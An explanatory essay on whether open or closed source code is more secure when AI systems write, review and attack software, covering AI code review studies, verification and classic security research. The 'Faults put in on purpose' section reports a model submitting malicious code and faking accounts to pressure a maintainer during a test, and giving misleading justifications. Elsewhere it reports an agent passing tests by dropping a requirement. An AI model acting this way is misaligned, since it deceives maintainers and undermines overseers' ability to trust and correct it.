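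Paying only for searches may even make things worse for those volunteers. By 22 May 2026, Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations early access to Mythos, had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of patches for only 97 of them, according to figures relayed by Openwall (2026). Some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them, but the gap is wide. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, and that some banks used AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

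Many of these reports are duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same tools and finding the same bugs. This undermines the old hope that many readers will notice different things. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, concludes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that outside reports have lost much of their value. Maintainers can now run the models themselves, and the hard work is deciding which findings are real and fixing those bugs.

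Supporters of open source reply that the users of shared code should pay for fixing bugs as well as finding them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes that organisations analyse the open-source software they depend on and send the maintainers tested patches. It suggests judging these efforts by how many fixes a project accepts per hour of its maintainers' time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a step in that direction, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

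Open-source projects have also received some money for security work. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a 2025 audit of PHP's core, and the PHP Foundation then won a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds security work (PHP Foundation, 2026). The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that the foundation's new team spoke to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of potential flaws within about a month of starting. These efforts did not prevent the trouble in October, though they may have prevented other problems that never became known. Alpha-Omega argues that payment turns security work from a favour into a responsibility. When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for July 2026, it still promised to handle emergencies for customers with support contracts.

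The reply is fairly convincing for software as important as PHP or OpenSSL, because governments and large companies have an obvious interest in it. None of them will audit one dental practice's appointment page. The practice may still benefit indirectly if its program uses well-known libraries to log patients in and store their records. But AI makes it easier to do without such libraries. Breunig quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who prefers to have a model copy simple functions out of a library instead of depending on it. The practice would then have its own copy of the login code, and a later repair to the library would not fix that copy.

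## The case for trusting tests and AI review when no person reads the code

Some people expect humans to read very little code in future, public or not, and want trust in a program to rest on other evidence. People who want code hidden and people who want it published both assume that somebody will read it. Osmani once advised programmers to review every generated line. Two years later, in September 2026, he argued that every change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that the review need not be a careful human reading of every line.

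Osmani expects each industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust it. How soon that happens depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo the failures that the checks miss. A company can fix a misaligned button on a web page in minutes, but a dental practice can't take back patient records that a stranger has copied.

Programmers already trust compilers without reading the binaries they produce. But an AI system doesn't reliably give the same answer twice, so Osmani thinks nobody can certify it once and then trust everything it writes. The trust has to come from checks on each piece of code.

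*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) had already recommended a similar process. An AI system reviews a change, and its author revises it until the AI has no more suggestions. A person called the "Review Responsible" then decides whether someone should also read the code, depending on how critical or complex the change is.

### The limits of reading

Depierre, a sceptic about AI coding tools, summarises the research on human review in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026). Reviewers find few further faults after about an hour, and they rarely review well at more than 400 lines an hour. He guesses that most people could manage two one-hour sessions a day, or 800 lines. If an AI agent writes 8,000 lines in a day, reviewing them properly would take ten people. Depierre concludes that AI can't speed up programming by much, while Osmani, who accepts that people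 can't keep up, concludes that review has to change.

Human review also does much more than catch bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. Most of the others shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's habits. A team that stops reading code may therefore miss fewer additional bugs than it fears, but an AI reviewer that only looks for bugs won't replace the other benefits of human review.

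AI review can also catch bugs that a company's existing checks miss. Osmani reports that Anthropic re-examined the bugs that caused past incidents on its claude.ai service and concluded that an AI reviewer checking each change would have stopped about a third of them before release.

### Checking one function

Suppose the dental practice has asked an AI system to add the missing check on who may open an appointment. The AI system writes a function of about ten lines that compares the logged-in patient's surname and date of birth with those on the appointment, and shows the appointment if both match. The function has a hidden fault. Twins usually share both, so one twin can open the other's appointments.

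A test runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the result with the right answer. One test might confirm that Ms Ahmed can open her own appointment, and another that Mr Brown can't open it. The function passes both. A test with twins would expose the fault, but only if somebody thinks to write one. If the AI system that overlooked twins when writing the function also writes the tests, it may well overlook them again.

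Passing tests can mean very little if the tests leave out an important requirement. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data, and still passed its tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks. Some of the stronger tests may check for more than the task required, so the true share of wrong patches is probably lower.

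A specification states what the function must do. The function breaks a specification that lets patients open only their own appointments, but meets one that requires the program to show an appointment whenever the surname and date of birth match. The dental manager can't read the code but can read the second requirement, and may remember last week's twins, who share a surname and date of birth. Many more people can check specifications than code, which is a good reason to move human attention to specifications. An AI reviewer needs a specification too. Without one, according to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), it "checks the code against itself, not against intent."

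Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input the proof's assumptions cover. Those inputs would include twins even if nobody had thought of them. If the specification limits patients to opening their own appointments, the attempted proof fails and exposes the fault, but the proof succeeds despite the fault if the specification mentions only surnames and birth dates.

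Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. Mistakes in the proof don't matter, because a small, separately verified program checks each step and rejects invalid ones. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for the project, according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to, because the checking program verifies it.

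These proofs establish only that a program won't crash, misuse memory or fail one of its built-in checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a computer. The dental function could pass a proof of this kind even though it shows a twin the wrong appointment, because it does so without crashing.

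In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a verification firm, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the assumptions, because proofs have become easier to produce. The runtime, the supporting software a verified program runs on, can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that feeding automatically generated inputs to a verified compression program exposed a memory fault in its runtime.

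Monitoring the program while people use it might catch a crash, or one account opening hundreds of appointments in a night. But a twin who opens a brother's appointment looks like any other patient, so the practice would probably learn of that fault from a complaint.

### How many faults reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers on 1,000 real faults from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these faults before the change was accepted, and people found the other half only afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the project and the change without being told that there was a fault, and succeeded if its five most important findings included the fault.

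The best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of the faults in the sample, at an average cost of about $3 per change. Human reviewers had caught 50%, but that figure follows from how the researchers built the sample and doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the faults that people had missed, or 32.1% of the whole sample, so together they caught 82.1%. The sample leaves out any faults that nobody has found yet.

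The combined figure is based on the assumption that people given an AI review would still find everything they found without one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that gives some reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. An AI review may draw people's attention to the faults it lists and away from others.

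AI reviewers are improving quickly. The best model from February 2026 caught 47.7% of the faults, and the best from July caught 71.9%. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 faults from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of the private faults were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, so a reviewer more often had to understand the rest of the project. When code is hidden, no outside reader can catch what the AI reviewer misses. Yang and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports shipping without human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

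Shen and colleagues set a harder task by choosing patches that had already passed their tests. They gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches to review, 55 wrong and 35 correct, for Django, a framework for building websites. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. No model accepted a smaller share at any setting. The models rejected a correct patch in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

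The researchers' own check weakens this result. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required the behaviour the patch got wrong, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted it. However, two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool, which gave them a reason to want a better score.

The two experiments' results are more consistent than they look. Yang and colleagues counted a fault as caught if the AI reviewer mentioned it, while Shen and colleagues required the reviewer to reject the patch. Tests had also already removed the easier faults from the second experiment, which makes it closer to the situation of a team that ships unread code, since the team's agents usually revise the code until it passes the tests.

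About 167 of every 1,000 Django patches that pass the original tests are wrong, judging by the stronger tests. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the correct ones would let through 75 wrong patches and 758 correct ones. By this rough calculation, the share of wrong patches would fall from about 17% to 9%, which is a worthwhile gain for a few cents per review but still leaves many wrong patches accepted.

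People and AI reviewers also tend to notice different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, but about 40% of the many other issues it raised were meaningful. Yang and colleagues found that people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at spotting severe faults.

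False alarms were a bigger problem in some other experiments. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* found that models gave wrong suggestions for up to 24.8% of correct pieces of code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed instructions can make a model more likely to report faults in correct code. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of their AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to Osmani, though a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

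### Shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they always miss the same faults, 30% still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that a writing model and a reviewing model from the same family are likely to miss the same faults, because they share their design, training data and training goals. A model that treats a surname and a date of birth as enough to identify a patient will write the dental function on that assumption and then approve it.

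There is some evidence of such overlap, though little of it comes from code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, based largely on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that one model, DeepSeek-V3, was more inclined to judge its own programming solutions correct.

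Song tested AI review by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the ten items that were programs, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, even though it was reviewing its own work. The study was small and used automated scoring, so it gives only weak support for paying a second AI company to check the first one's code.

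Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues describe a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, that all the models they compared approved. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do, and the models treated these statements as evidence that the code did it.

Running the code avoids that problem because a misleading comment doesn't affect the result. A test with twins would expose the flaw in the dental function whatever its comments said. Yet the AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment spent only about 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching it. A team may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from another model that reads the code.

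### Faults put in on purpose

These experiments mostly concern honest mistakes, but an AI system might also write harmful code deliberately. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the change.

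The conditions were unusual. The institute had given the model a hacking exercise with internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were switched off. So the incident doesn't tell us how often a coding assistant would do such a thing in ordinary work, but it does mean a team can't assume every fault in AI-written code is an accident.

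Checks that work well against accidents may often miss sabotage. A model that is hiding a fault can look at the tests and put the fault where they don't reach. For example, it could make the dental function treat one long, meaningless surname as a match for every patient. Tests with ordinary names would miss this, but requiring a proof that patients can open only their own appointments would expose it, because the proof has to cover every surname. An AI reviewer might notice the odd name, but Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy in detecting deliberately harmful patches.

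Asking the model to explain itself may not help much either. The institute's researchers replayed the scenario, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. In January 2026, Osmani's *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* had listed intent among the things that people should still review. A person who read the dental function would probably ask why the strange surname was there, but in a program of 10,000 lines, someone would first have to decide to read that function.

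### Who decides what to read

Most teams are already partway to Osmani's position, but few have the other checks firmly in place. In November 2026, Kerner reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded, sponsored the survey. 47% of respondents said their organisations let AI agents review their own code, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before accepting it.

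Manual review of AI-generated code is often shallow. Some 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Osmani's approach depends on a person who can tell which changes need a closer look, and 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones do. Only 14% worked for organisations with clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, and a team that doesn't track them can hardly tell whether its checks are working.

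The survey also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system accepts it. The most common answer, given by 48% of respondents, was the person who requested the change, while 14% named the person who approved it. In the dental practice, the manager requests the change. Being accountable gives the manager a reason to pay for good checks but doesn't help them judge whether the checks are good.

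CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner about a more careful version of the approach. Most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects that each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review may not ship unreviewed changes again until their record improves. Gill would have changes to payments, database structure or authorisation rules reviewed by an engineer who knows that part of the program.

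The dental function is an authorisation rule, so under this policy an engineer would read its ten lines even if nobody read the rest of the program. That seems a much better use of an engineer's time than skimming thousands of lines. But if the practice keeps its tests and review records private, along with its code, its patients will have to trust its word that an engineer read the function.

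## Have open or closed programs been more secure?

Open and closed programs that do the same job, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer, have existed for decades, so researchers can compare their security. A comparison of 17 well-known programs, with data up to early 2009, found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds. Such research dates from a time when people looked for flaws by hand or with much simpler tools, so the results may not hold now that AI systems do much of the searching.

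### Why the effects might cancel out

The security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions, whether the source is public makes no difference to security in the long run. Hiding the source slows down both attackers and the testers whose reports would have led to repairs. He had first proved this in 2002, which caused some alarm among people who took it to mean that openness never matters.

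The proof treats the search for flaws as a series of random tests. Each flaw has its own rate E, the chance that one hour of searching will find it. If the owner repairs every flaw as soon as someone finds it, a flaw survives t hours of searching with probability e^(−Et), which falls quickly for obvious flaws and slowly for obscure ones. The expected number of flaws found in the next hour is the sum of E × e^(−Et) over all flaws. Anderson and two colleagues had shown that in a large program this sum stays close to K/t over a wide range of t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. The next flaw therefore takes about t/K hours to find, so doubling the hours of searching and repair doubles the time an attacker needs to find one.

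If hiding the source makes every flaw λ (lambda) times harder to find, each rate E becomes E/λ, and the sum becomes 1/λ × K/(t/λ), which is still K/t. The first λ appears because the attacker finds flaws more slowly, and the second because the testers did too.

Suppose K is 2, λ is 5 and the defenders have searched a program for 1,000 hours. If everyone has the source, an attacker needs about 500 hours to find the next flaw. If nobody has it, in 1,000 hours the defenders find only as many flaws as they would in 200 hours with the source. Someone with the source would then need 100 hours to find the next flaw, and an attacker without it would need five times as long, or 500 hours again.

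In practice, the owner of a closed program has its source, which gives closed programs a security advantage. Open programs may gain their own advantage by attracting outside defenders. The table also shows both of these cases, with an assumed 9,000 hours of work contributed by outsiders to an open program.

| Who has the source | Defenders' search, in hours with the source | Attacker's time to the next flaw |
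|---|---|---|
| Everyone; only the owner searches | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| Nobody | 200 | 500 hours |
| Only the owner | 1,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Everyone; strangers help the owner | 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

In this model, publishing the source protects a program better if the owner and strangers together search more than λ times as much as the owner would alone. Strangers would have to search for more than 4,000 hours if λ is 5, or more than 200 if λ is 1.2. If a program attracts no outside help, as is likely for the dental practice's, keeping its code private is safer in the model at any λ above 1. Anderson cited a 1999 estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature programs, but that was long before attackers had AI.

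A popular closed program also gets a lot of outside testing. Anderson gave the example of a commercial product that dozens of employees test with the source before tens of thousands of volunteers test it without. He argued that even if λ were 100, the volunteers' efforts would soon outweigh the employees'. Most of the useful testing would then come from people who can't read the source, which brings the program closer to the case in which nobody has it.

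### When the cancelling fails

The proof holds only if there are many independent flaws, testers find them at random, and owners repair them immediately. The dental program does not meet the first condition because it has only two known faults. Secrecy affects these two faults differently, and an average λ would hide that difference.

Owners often fail to meet the last condition. Anderson cites a study of IBM's mainframe software which found that IBM repaired bugs the eighth time customers reported them. His own group had dealt with vendors who kept quiet about flaws and issued patches only when forced to, for example by television coverage. An owner who searches in private but doesn't fix the flaws gets none of the 2,500 hours in the table.

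Flaws may also be related, so that finding one leads to finding others. For some 20 years, banks had protected the PINs of cash machine cards with special processors whose design few outsiders paid attention to. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The design's obscurity had kept away attackers as well as anyone who might have got it improved.

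An extreme example in Anderson's paper shows that a great many obscure flaws favour attack over defence. A program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker can use any of them, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours removes only about 1,000 flaws, so the attacker's job is almost as easy as before.

In this example, if defenders can barely reduce the number of flaws even with the source, withholding it hardly hurts them, but an attacker facing a λ of 5 needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000. The case for publishing the source therefore depends on whether finding and repairing flaws substantially reduces the number left.

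### Do repairs use up the flaws?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding and repairing flaws leaves a program with noticeably fewer of them. If it did, reports of new flaws in any one version should become rarer as it ages. He checked two closed operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in reports for any of them. He then pooled almost 1,400 flaws from many programs and ignored several biases that would exaggerate any decline. Even so, his most optimistic estimate was that people take about two and a half years to find half of a program's flaws.

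His data had serious gaps. His database didn't record when each flaw had entered the code, so he had to infer it from the oldest version listed. He also didn't know how many people were looking for flaws, so a steady number of reports could mean either that the supply of flaws wasn't running out or that more people were searching a shrinking supply.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, answered with much better data on a single program. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first and anyone can look up every change to its code. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They took 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each by hand to the release that introduced it.

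Of these flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. Code from that version also made up at least 61% of the last version, so the old code seems to have been about as prone to flaws as the new. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. By the end of the period, people had reported about two thirds of the original flaws, according to an estimate from a statistical model that fitted the data.

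So repairs did reduce the number of original flaws in OpenBSD, but slowly. Half of those that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, even though specialists had audited the program and anyone could read its code. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos later found must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. This gives little support to the idea that readers of public code will quickly notice its flaws.

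Outsiders can't collect the same data on closed programs, because dating a flaw in this way requires the full history of the source code, which the owner keeps private. The data on open programs are therefore not evidence that closed programs did better.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in Firefox from 2011 onwards. Both programs became less vulnerable as they aged, though their developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD, perhaps because Firefox has a much larger community of developers and publishes several test versions. Yet Firefox had almost ten times as many known flaws for its size. Both programs are open, so openness cannot explain that difference.

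This evidence suggests that publishing code is most likely to improve security when the code stays much the same for years, because repairs accumulate. Most of OpenBSD's code did stay the same, unlike the code of a program that AI agents keep rewriting.

### Do two people find the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw also stops an attacker only if the attacker would otherwise have found that same flaw. Rescorla thought this unlikely and concluded that it might be better not to announce most flaws.

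He compares the harm from announcing a flaw with the harm from keeping quiet about it. A researcher who announces a flaw along with its patch also alerts attackers, who will break into the machines of users who are slow to install the patch. Call the harm from those break-ins C. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again and it does no harm. But with probability p an attacker finds it, exploits it privately, causing additional harm D, and is eventually noticed, after which the public break-ins happen anyway. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if p × (C + D) is greater than C.

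Suppose the public break-ins would cost $100,000 and the private ones $20,000. The researcher should then announce the flaw only if the chance that an attacker will find it is above 83%. Rescorla argued that private break-ins usually cost much less than public ones, because someone soon notices private attacks, whereas many users take months to install a patch. He also argued that an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaw as the researcher. If a program has many flaws and people find them in random order, two people will seldom find the same one.

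A critic on a mailing list replied that his experience with the bugs he found had taught him the opposite. In a discussion of *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) conceded that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins to study how often people independently find the same flaw. The bulletins credit the people who report each flaw. When a bulletin credited more than one, he contacted them or read their accounts to find out whether they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with credited reporters between 2002 and 2004, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent discoverers before Microsoft released a patch. In one case the second report came nine days after the first.

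The true share was probably higher. Microsoft usually needed less than three months to patch a flaw, which left little time for someone else to find it, and it may not have credited every reporter. The bulletins also can't show how often a criminal had found the same flaw and kept it secret.

Ozment suggested several reasons why discoveries coincide. People use similar tools and concentrate on the same small, security-critical parts of a program. When someone describes a new type of flaw, others go looking for more examples. Certain kinds of software also become popular targets for a while. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software that handles image files.

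This evidence disproves Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to ignore, but doesn't by itself overturn his conclusion. If a flaw had an 8% chance of rediscovery every three months, the chance over two years would be just under 50%, well short of the 83% in the example. Counting attackers who find flaws without reporting them would raise that figure, and AI may have raised it much further. In 2026 Torvalds complained that researchers with the same tools were sending him the same Linux bugs, which suggests that separate searches now find the same flaws far more often than they did in 2004.

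Rescorla noted a possible advantage of closed source. The owner of a closed program can fix a flaw in a routine update without announcing it, and so avoid much of the cost C. An open project generally can't, because anyone can read the change. He was unsure how well this works for installed software, but it should work well for a hosted service, where attackers never receive the update.

### A comparison of 17 programs

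In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) directly compared eight open and nine closed programs in wide use, matched by purpose as far as he could. They included browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. For each, he collected the flaws listed in the American government's National Vulnerability Database as of January 2009 and checked by hand whether the vendor had released a patch by the end of February. The database scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and he counted scores of 7 or more as highly severe.

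| | Open programs | Closed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the typical flaw (median) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws that were highly severe (median) | 30% | 46% |
| Share of flaws without a patch (median) | 17.6% | 30.4% |
| Share of flaws without a patch (lowest to highest) | 5% to 26% | 4% to 66% |

Open programs did better on all three medians, but Schryen found no statistically significant difference in severity. If openness had no effect, a gap in typical severity at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). For the share of highly severe flaws, the figure is 6% (p = 0.06). Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. Schryen reported no significance test for the share of flaws without a patch.

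Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open, mainly because closed programs differed so much in the share of flaws left unpatched. Microsoft had left only 4% of the flaws in its Office programs unpatched, but about 30% of those in Windows and two thirds of those in Internet Explorer and the email program Outlook Express. All of these programs were closed, so openness can't explain the difference. Microsoft seems to have decided product by product which flaws were worth repairing. In Internet Explorer, the typical patched flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and the typical unpatched one 5.0. Apple left less than 7% of the flaws in its operating system unpatched.

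None of the open programs had a record as bad as Internet Explorer's, and Schryen acknowledged that open development seems to prevent extremely bad patching. That may be right, since users of an open program can fix it themselves if the developers won't. But the three worst records all belonged to Microsoft products, so they might equally reflect that company's priorities at the time.

### How little 17 programs can rule out

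Finding no significant difference in such a small sample is not good evidence that there was none. Comparing each of the eight open programs with each of the nine closed ones gives 72 pairs. If openness had no effect, the closed program should have the larger share of highly severe flaws in about 36 pairs. In Schryen's data, it had the larger share in 56, and 57 would have been significant under the test he used.

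The sample is also less varied than it looks. Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs. Windows 2000 and Windows XP share much of their code and had exactly the same proportion of highly severe flaws. The two versions of Linux, Red Hat and Debian, package many of the same components and had almost identical scores. Counting each pair as one program would reduce the sample to 15.

Much of the gap in severity comes from operating systems. The typical flaw scored 4.9 in both versions of Linux and about 7 in Windows and Apple's system. Among email programs, the open one did worse, with Thunderbird at 6.8 and Outlook Express at 5.1. The two web servers tied. The study is therefore consistent with open programs having a moderate advantage or hardly any, but it doesn't support the claim that closed programs were substantially safer.

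It also doesn't show whether flaws were repaired faster in open or closed programs, because Schryen found the recorded disclosure dates too unreliable to use. Ozment reports that Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to patch the 14 flaws with several discoverers, while OpenBSD's developers said that a fix typically needed about an hour's work. However, a flaw that stays unpatched for longer has more time to be reported a second time, so those 14 probably took longer to patch than most. Ozment also points out that Microsoft has to consider far more customers' systems when it tests each patch.

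### What a count of flaws measures

The studies share a problem that careful statistics can't remove. They count published flaws, and that count depends on how many flaws exist, how hard people look for them and whether anyone announces what they find.

A hypothetical open program has 100 flaws and a closed one has 200. Searchers find 40% of the open program's flaws and publish them all. They find only 15% of the closed program's flaws, or 30, and the vendor repairs 10 of those without disclosing them. The public record then lists 40 flaws for the open program and 20 for the closed one, although the closed one started with twice as many.

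Such records are hard to interpret. Internet Explorer 7, a closed program, had fewer published flaws than Firefox 2, an open one, but more that remained unpatched. Between the browsers' release in October 2006 and January 2009, 74 flaws were published for Internet Explorer and 167 for Firefox, of which 49 and 34 respectively still had no patch. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) studied 17 programs and found that flaws were disclosed more often in the open program in half of the comparisons, with no difference in the rest. This could mean that open programs had more flaws, or that their flaws were easier to find and report.

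Several findings suggest that effort strongly influences flaw counts. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of flaws in open and closed software and found that outside factors affected the rate of discovery much more than software quality did. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined repairs to Mozilla software, including Firefox, and to the Tomcat web server. The number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have found more flaws, though a rush of flaws might also have brought in more people to repair them.

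Anderson ran into the same difficulty with Windows and Linux, which each had about fifty reported flaws a year in the early 2000s. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, and according to his model the extra testing should have made it 10 to 20 times more reliable. Since it wasn't, he supposed that Linux had started with better code or had more effective testers. Both explanations are plausible, but people who found a flaw in Linux may also have been more likely to publish it.

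Unreported repairs also distort the record. They are easiest for closed vendors, because outsiders can't see the change, but open projects have made them too. Before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, OpenBSD's developers audited their code and repaired numerous flaws without reporting them, though researchers can still search the old code for those repairs.

Even a perfect count would say little about hosted services and one-off programs, whose flaws seldom enter the public databases.

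### What a fair comparison would need

The best test would compare open and closed versions of the same program. Comparing different programs can't separate the effect of openness from the programmers' skill, the age of the code or the number of attackers. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked for studies of programs that had split into open and closed versions. Ideally, chance would decide which version to publish, because owners who expect their code to embarrass them may prefer to keep it closed.

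Researchers would also have to measure how much effort goes into searching for flaws. Ozment and Schechter could not adjust their results for it, because reports of flaws don't include how many people looked, for how long or with what skill. Effort may be easier to measure with AI systems, since a company can record how much it spends on each search. Researchers would need to include searches that found nothing.

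To compare the security of open and closed programs, researchers would need several dates for each flaw. Shi and colleagues list six: when the flaw entered a published version, when someone discovered it, when an attacker first exploited it, when the public learned of it, when the developer released a patch and when users installed it. Attackers' discoveries often remain unknown, and the installation date differs from one user to the next. A comparison that stopped at the patch's release would make a vendor's program look more secure than it was if customers took a year to install the patch.

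Finally, the comparison should include successful attacks and the harm they did as well as flaws, because fifty flaws that nobody exploits do less harm to a program's users than a single flaw that exposes all their records.

Researchers could compare Cal.com's closed commercial product with its open version, Cal.diy. The comparison would be far from perfect, because the two versions had already diverged when the company closed its code, and the closed one has more valuable data to protect. Researchers would need access to the private code's full history, the company's unannounced fixes, and its records of attacks and searches for security flaws. Cal.com could grant that access under a confidentiality agreement without making the code public again.

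## Does hiding the source still slow attackers who use AI?

Hiding the source still slows attackers who use AI, but probably by less than the factor of 3 to 5 that Anderson cited from 1999. In four experiments published between April and October 2026, researchers gave AI agents the same programs with and without the source. By a rough calculation, the agents needed between one and three times as much effort without it. These tests avoid the main weakness of older comparisons, such as Firefox against Internet Explorer, because only the agent's access to the source changes, not the program or its flaws.

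### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the dental program's source can have an AI agent read every line that fetches an appointment, along with the names and comments that explain the code. The agent can also run its own copy of the program to test suspected flaws.

An attacker with only the binary can also run a copy in private, as often as they like. The binary contains everything the program does, but usually not the comments or the names programmers gave its parts, so an attacker's AI agent has to work out, for example, that a certain block of instructions looks up a patient.

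An attacker of a hosted service has neither, and can only send requests and study the replies.

The factor λ describes how much extra work attackers must do without the source, but researchers seldom measure it directly. They usually give each agent a fixed budget and count how often it succeeds, so λ has to be estimated by comparing success rates.

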